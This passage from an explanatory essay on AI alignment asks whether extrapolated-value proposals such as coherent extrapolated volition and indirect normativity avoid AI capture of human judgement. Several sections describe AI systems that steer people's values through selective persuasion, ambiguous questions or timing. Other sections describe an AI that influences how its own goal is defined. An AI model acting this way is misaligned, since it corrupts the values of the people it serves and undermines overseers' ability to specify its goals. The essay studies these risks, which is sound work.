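| Laboratory | Wen and colleagues | Evaluators who accepted wrong answers | Not the subject |
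| Laboratory | Cheng and colleagues | Probably, through one-sided accounts | Intentions changed, but the reported results do not establish a change in values |
| Real use | Sharma and colleagues | Signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations | None detected |

None of these studies shows that training on approval caused a lasting change in real people's values. The lasting shifts in moral judgement described earlier came from chatbots that researchers had set up to produce them, not from training on ratings.

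Sharma and colleagues found no users who had adopted the AI's values and were content with them, but this is weak evidence that there were none. They could see only one conversation at a time, and recognised a distorted moral judgement mainly when the user expressed regret in that conversation. Such a user would have nothing to regret, and would probably have given a thumbs-up.

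## Whether idealised or extrapolated values escape the problem

An AI system could try to work out what people would approve of if they knew more and had thought for longer, instead of learning from what they approve of now. Flattering someone today would not change the answer. But the answer depends on an imagined process of reflection, and the facts, stories and arguments the person encounters in that process could also capture their judgement.

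AI researchers call this approach indirect normativity. According to the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, it specifies an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The values this produces are a person's or group's extrapolated values.

### The adviser who knows everything

Philosophers had already used this idea to explain what is good for a person. In two papers from 1986, "Moral Realism" and "Facts and Values", Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk because it is familiar and comforting. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, the version of him who knows everything about his body and situation, would want him to want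 clear fluids. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, rather than for himself, because someone who knows everything has different needs. Lonnie-Plus would not need a guidebook, for instance, but would want Lonnie to carry one.

Correcting the mistake about milk doesn't change Lonnie's aims, since he wanted to feel better all along. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that idealisation can play very different roles in such theories, and that both critics and defenders have overlooked this. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, observes that people usually want idealisation both to correct mistakes about means and to turn a person's conflicting wishes into a consistent set of values.

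### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal of this kind for a superintelligent AI. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

The full proposal covers all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. The AI therefore does not count the killing as part of his volition.

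The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, though a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to track three quantities, which he admitted were makeshift.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | Someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can foresee |
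| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | Someone would not want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now | At a short distance they would readily agree, while at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible |

All three make the AI more reluctant to act, but they count less against preventing something than against bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If spread and muddle become too great, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

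Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky had doubts about some of these rules. He now saw the procedure as a way for humanity to choose something better, which might be another AI, a constitution or a different method of extrapolation. A rule that demands wide agreement could then trap people in the programmers' first attempt. He left the rules about agreement and influence in the essay, but said they belonged in the starting procedure only if they did not trap people in this way.

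*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, describes the proposal as unsuitable for anyone's first advanced AI. It also argues that the AI should not simply predict what civilisation will believe in a thousand years, because by then people trying to improve their own brains might have accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss, and their approval would be no guide to what is good.

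### A person who reflects for centuries

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tried to specify such a goal precisely. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises it, the method combines a mathematical model of one human brain with a description of an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is whatever the simulated person finally comes up with. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this goal to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but hard to calculate. The AI would not have to run the simulation if it could estimate the result another way. Christiano considered this the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

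In a discussion of the proposal, one reader noticed a way for the AI to influence its own goal. The simulated person might think about what the AI would do with each possible answer and choose accordingly. The AI's behaviour would then affect how its goal is defined, so the AI could favour behaviour that leads to an easy goal. Another reader suggested that the simulation should take no input from the AI, but the simulated person would then have less opportunity to find out how the AI might misuse the answer.

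Christiano's later version uses the judgements of people who live in the real world, protected by their AI, and pass difficult questions on to their wiser future selves. He preferred this because people in very strange hypothetical circumstances might reach bad conclusions. Its own weakness is that someone who discovers that their history went wrong has a reason to keep quiet, because an honest answer would lead the AI to choose another history in which they do not exist.

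### The objection in five steps

Like the sealed-envelope remedy, extrapolation removes an AI's incentive to change living people in order to get an easier goal. That does not make the hypothetical judgement sound. The objection runs as follows:

1. Extrapolation exposes a modelled person to new information and arguments.
2. Features of this material other than its truth can change what the person values.
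3. The person's final view depends on which material they meet and in what order.
4. No neutral rule settles the selection and the order.
5. So the procedure either inherits the problem of captured judgement or needs a solution to it before it can begin.

### Whether extrapolation can stop at facts

A cautious designer might limit extrapolation to plain facts, such as where the diamond is. The modelled person would still learn new things, but few that could change their values. This would work well for a being whose values are already complete. Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot reserved for its goal. Clippy can learn any number of facts without changing its goal, and anyone can read that goal in the slot.

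People have no such slot, and facts alone do not resolve their inner conflicts. Alex Flint, an AI researcher, makes a related point with a robot vacuum cleaner. Given a floor plan of the whole Earth and a better planning program, it will sweep more floors without ever evaluating whether sweeping matters. Someone who has always followed local conventions might hope that wisdom would change their aims, not just help them conform more efficiently.

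Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to include moral growth for the same reason. People once considered slavery normal, and he thought present customs, perhaps even sending children to school, might one day horrify us as much as slavery does now. To allow for such discoveries, a procedure has to let the modelled person's values change.

### Accidental corruption by a well-meaning AI

The persuasion experiments described earlier show that people respond to more than the truth of what they hear. In 2018 Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, argued that this weakness is dangerous even without a hostile AI. Image classifiers often fail on pictures unlike those they were trained on, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable in situations unlike those in which people formed them.

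He described several ways in which an AI that sincerely wants to help could corrupt people's values:

- It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up.
- It might invent pleasures that some part of their motivation could not resist.
- While trying to find out what they most want, it might in effect search for whatever their judgement is worst at handling.
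- If they asked for moral arguments, it might produce some that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

An extrapolation procedure could do any of these things to a simulated person, and could do them faster.

One researcher replied that people, unlike image classifiers, can protect themselves by reasoning explicitly and noticing when a situation is strange. This ability has worked in environments very different from the one it evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction, and gave cults and Nazism as possible examples. These examples make the danger credible, but they don't show how often careful reflection would go wrong.

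The claim that something other than truth can move people is harder to state for values than for facts. Carlsmith examines the view that whatever a person's idealised self would value is what is valuable for that person. On this view, there is no separate truth about values against which to check an argument. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that reading it would make them an egoist too. The altruist may call this brainwashing now, but would call it an insight after reading the novel.

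We can test for selectivity by asking whether the same method would have worked for the opposite conclusion. That test does not settle this case, because the novel might work only with its particular message. People who believe in an independent moral truth can say that the novel misleads its readers if egoism is false. Others have to say that readers have good reason to reject how it changes them, and explain what that reason is.

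### One person and two reading orders

An invented example, based on the egoist novel, shows how the order of reading can matter. Nadia's moral view lies on a scale from −10, where she cares only about herself, to +10, where she cares equally about everyone. She reads the novel and a memoir by an aid worker that makes altruism attractive. Each book moves her 4 points in its direction if she is neutral or already on its side, but only 1 point if she is on the other side, because she then reads it critically.

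| Nadia's view before reading | After the novel, then the memoir | After the memoir, then the novel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | +3 |
| +1 | +4 | +4 |
| −1 | −4 | −4 |

If Nadia starts at 0 and reads the novel first, she moves to −4, and the memoir then brings her back to −3. If she keeps rereading the books in the same order, she ends up between −9 and −10. If she starts with the memoir instead, she ends up at the other end of the scale. Either way, she has read both books many times and is confident in her view, so giving her full information would not remove the difference.

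The order matters here because Nadia weighs each book by what she already believes. If she gave both books a fixed weight of 4, she would finish at 0 in either order. Someone would then have to choose those weights. In science, we can base weights on how often similar evidence has led to the truth, but we can't do this for values if there is no independent truth about them.

The philosopher David Sobel raised a related difficulty in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). Reports may not be enough to teach an ideal adviser what different lives are like, so the adviser may need to experience them. If the adviser lives them one after another and remembers each, the earlier lives affect the later ones. Someone who has lived in a great city, for example, can no longer find out what it is like to know only a small village. The adviser could instead forget each life before the next and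 recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that this would give the adviser a single point of view from which to compare the lives fairly.

Real people's values also depend on chance encounters. Carlsmith imagines someone who meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, starts reading Seneca, and makes friends with libertarians. Such cases show that the route matters within an ordinary life. Nobody knows whether it would still matter after centuries of careful reflection, because nobody has ever extrapolated a person's values. In the table, it may or may not matter, since a small initial leaning is enough to bring Nadia to the same view by both routes.

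### Looking for a neutral rule

Nobody could have full information and remain much like an ordinary human, although it seems a neutral standard because it favours no particular value. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny flowing mirrors and cannot explain why in terms that Carlsmith would understand. This version says that choosing the alternative, a world of happy puppies, would be a terrible mistake. He may have discovered something precious, or may have become an alien whose wishes no longer matter to the original Carlsmith.

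Connie Rosati made a similar objection to ideal advisers in 1995, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good". She argued that a person's character affects how they experience a life, and that different lives can require traits that cannot exist together in one person. An adviser able to appreciate them all might have a character so different from ours that we would have no reason to accept its advice. Railton's approach of asking what the adviser wants for the actual person helps with differences in needs, like the one about the guidebook, but it doesn't explain why the adviser's values should have authority over the person's own.

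Designers could let people choose the method an AI uses to extrapolate their values, but people's present wishes about the method may conflict or be mistaken. Some people might choose a method that fixes their current prejudices forever. If designers instead ask which method people would choose after idealisation, they need another method to answer that question. A method also isn't justified just because the people it produces approve of it. Carlsmith notes that if someone brainwashed him into wanting only paperclips, he would probably also come to regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

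Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He wanted the procedure to extrapolate people in the way they would wish, and to be able to rewrite itself. But he accepted that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each acceptable by its own standards. He hoped that comparing the alternatives might show one to be clearly best.

A completely neutral rule therefore seems impossible to find, but that does not make every rule a form of capture. Arbital compares extrapolation to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to measure it. People who disagree about what is good might likewise agree on a fair procedure, especially before anyone knows its result. The comparison is imperfect because the mass of an electron does not depend on how it is measured, but the comparison still weakens the fifth step of the objection. Designers need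 to start with some standards for good reflection, such as accurate information and the freedom to reconsider, but those standards can be incomplete if the procedure can improve them.

### Dreams, tweets and astrology

Designers must decide which of an extrapolated person's mental states an AI should act on, as well as what that person would have read. Flint asks why the AI should act on what the person wants and not on what they dream about. Both occur in the mind, and Flint argues that the proposal contains no theory of why desires are the right thing to consult, even though most people would find an AI that followed someone's dreams absurd.

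He next asks how much of a person a model must contain. A simple model could record how often each word follows another in someone's tweets, but it would leave out whatever in that person can become wiser. A detailed language model trained on the same person's writing might also leave it out, while producing answers that sound far more convincing. Designers who rely on their own reaction to the result may be unable to tell nonsense from wisdom that is foreign to them.

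Flint also describes a world whose scientists believe in astrology. They build a simulated environment in which a person can reflect for a very long time, and keep adjusting it until it matches what they believe about the planets. The simulated person then discovers that the planets do control people's lives. The scientists' error now looks like the result of long study, even though no one tried to deceive the person.

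### Many routes and unselected reading

The most hopeful reply is that different paths of reflection may lead to much the same values. An AI could simulate Nadia with many reading orders and trust only the views on which the simulations agree. When she starts at 0, half of them end in egoism and half in altruism, so the AI should leave the question open. When she starts at +1, they all agree on one view, but when she starts at −1, they all agree on the opposite view, so agreement among simulations of one person may only reflect where that person started.

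The reply also assumes that the simulations do not share a cause of error. Carlsmith raises the possibility that an idea could take over every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. Suppose, for illustration, that one bad argument convinces everyone who meets it, and that each simulation has a 1% chance of meeting it in any year. About 10% of the simulations would hold the resulting view after ten years, 63% after a century and more than 99% after five centuries. Longer reflection would therefore produce more agreement, but that agreement would be weaker evidence that the view is right.

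Even if the routes converge, people may have reasons not to follow them. One of Carlsmith's readers noted that someone who is very unsure of their values has little to lose by deferring to a process of reflection, while someone with firm convictions could lose something they consider worth fighting for.

Another reply is that the modelled person should read material that nobody has chosen for its persuasiveness. This would help a great deal against a designer who wants a particular answer. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an AI that learns its values by asking questions could choose whom to ask, word its questions ambiguously, or wait until people were tired. Choosing the books and their reading order at random would prevent this kind of steering.

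Random selection would not make the reading neutral. Suppose Nadia starts at +1 and the library contains three egoist novels, each with the same effect, and one memoir. If she reads all four in a random order, she ends up an altruist only if the memoir is among the first two. Her final view then depends on chance, even though with one book of each kind she would have become an altruist in either order. Random selection also relies on the library being a fair sample of what there is to say, but the library contains only what people happened to write. Random selection is also hard to combine with full information, because someone who reads everything will eventually read the most dangerous book in the library.

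### Protected deliberation

Designers could also make reflection slower and safer. Carlsmith, for example, imagines ghostly copies of himself that can explore ideas, talk to other people and try out changes to their own minds. When one copy tries something risky, a crowd of others watches, ready to help if it goes wrong. That copy can also be compared with the ones that stayed behind, whereas an ordinary person can't meet who they would have been without a particular experience.

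In Nadia's case, one copy could read the novel and another the memoir, and both could then discuss what had changed with a third copy that had read neither. This might reveal that each reader had become more critical of the book they had not yet read, and the copies could agree to read each book twice, once looking for its strengths and once for its flaws. This assumes that the unchanged copy's judgement deserves some weight. It would help expose a craving or a trick, but it could also lead the copies to reject a real insight that the unchanged copy had not yet had.

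More checks are always possible. Carlsmith asks why ten copies should deliberate for a thousand years when a hundred could deliberate for a billion, with further copies checking every step. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who says the result of the deliberation defines what is good, but it matters less to someone who only wants better advice than they could get today. Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisers, and thinks people must still choose which of them to trust.

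Dai considered cutting off all outside contact as a defence against manipulation, since other humans might be passing on an AI's messages, but he thought this would badly damage a real person's moral development. A simulated person in a sealed environment would have the same problem unless the environment contained good company and honest critics, and its designers would have to decide who those were.

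### Acting on agreement, with a veto

An AI can avoid many disputed questions if it acts only where extrapolated wishes agree. In Arbital's example, people all want to be safe from a machine that would turn them into paperclips, but they disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should protect them from the machine and let them choose their own pizza. Both of Nadia's possible future selves would want her to have clean water and not to be killed, so the AI could act on those wishes without deciding between egoism and altruism.

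Arbital applies the same caution to one person with inconsistent preferences. Someone may prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could predict what this person would ask for after learning about the inconsistency. If the prediction varies wildly with how the AI explains the inconsistency, that suggests the explanation is producing the preference. The AI could then fall back on something simpler, such as letting the person pick.

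This approach assumes that the agreement goes far enough to be useful, and that leaving everything else alone is acceptable. The AI also needs a fair way to combine wishes when people disagree, and a reasonable-looking method can fail badly. Arbital reports a problem that Thomas Cederborg found in one proposal, in which representatives of different views bargain, and a randomly chosen one takes control if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people really want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this would be 100 times as bad for the others as a good future would be good. If the bargaining fails, the others can expect

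0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The 1% could demand almost all the resources in exchange for leaving everyone else alone, because even a future worth nothing to the others would be slightly better for them than the alternative.

A veto for people living now would be another safeguard. If Nadia saw that an AI was about to act on the view of her most selfish future self, she could stop it. Yudkowsky accepted a similar rule between humans. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should not claim to know better what he wants. But Yudkowsky did not think a powerful AI should always defer to a person's present wishes, since Fred might insist on something that would kill him.

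The veto works only if people's present judgement is sound enough to catch serious errors and they understand what they are voting on. An AI that explains a plan to them can also persuade them to accept it. A veto can block moral progress too, as slaveholders would once have vetoed abolition. Arbital also notes that extrapolation is partly meant to give programmers no opportunity to impose their own values, and that they regain this opportunity if they can check the result and reject it. A veto that can only delay an action, or that belongs to many people with different interests, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

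### When persuasion comes before reflection

All these replies start from the values of real people, which may already have changed. Suppose an AI had moved Nadia from +1 to −1 before anyone recorded her values. Her final view would be −4 instead of +4, whichever book she read first. Long reflection could thus turn a small, early influence into a settled conviction. The simulations would all agree, so a measure of spread would not reveal the influence.

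Dai also expected people to use AI systems to change one another's values deliberately. He thought attackers would have an advantage because an AI can easily measure whether someone has adopted a given view, whereas a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 finding that AI could out-persuade human experts gives his view some support. In the same year, Costello and colleagues showed that instructing an AI to argue accurately offered some defence against false factual claims, but values may be harder to protect.

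Human judgement could also be captured without anyone planning to manipulate the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that human culture has stayed fairly compatible with human needs partly because humans create it and pass it on. As AI systems take over more of this work, ideas could spread because they suit those systems or the institutions that use them. People who later reflected together would be using concepts and habits that had developed under this influence.

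In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also argued that collective reflection, even with advanced AI to help people reason, might not lead most people to converge on the right moral view or motivate them to act on it. They saw more hope in bargains between people who continue to disagree. But such bargains do not protect people whose aims someone else changed before the bargaining began.

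Designers could start from records of what people valued before persuasive AI became common. These records would exclude its influence, but they would also exclude everything people have learned since and preserve the prejudices of their time. Few people have left enough evidence for a detailed model of their values, so the AI would have to guess much of the starting point. In the example, an error of two points in that guess would be enough to reverse Nadia's final view.
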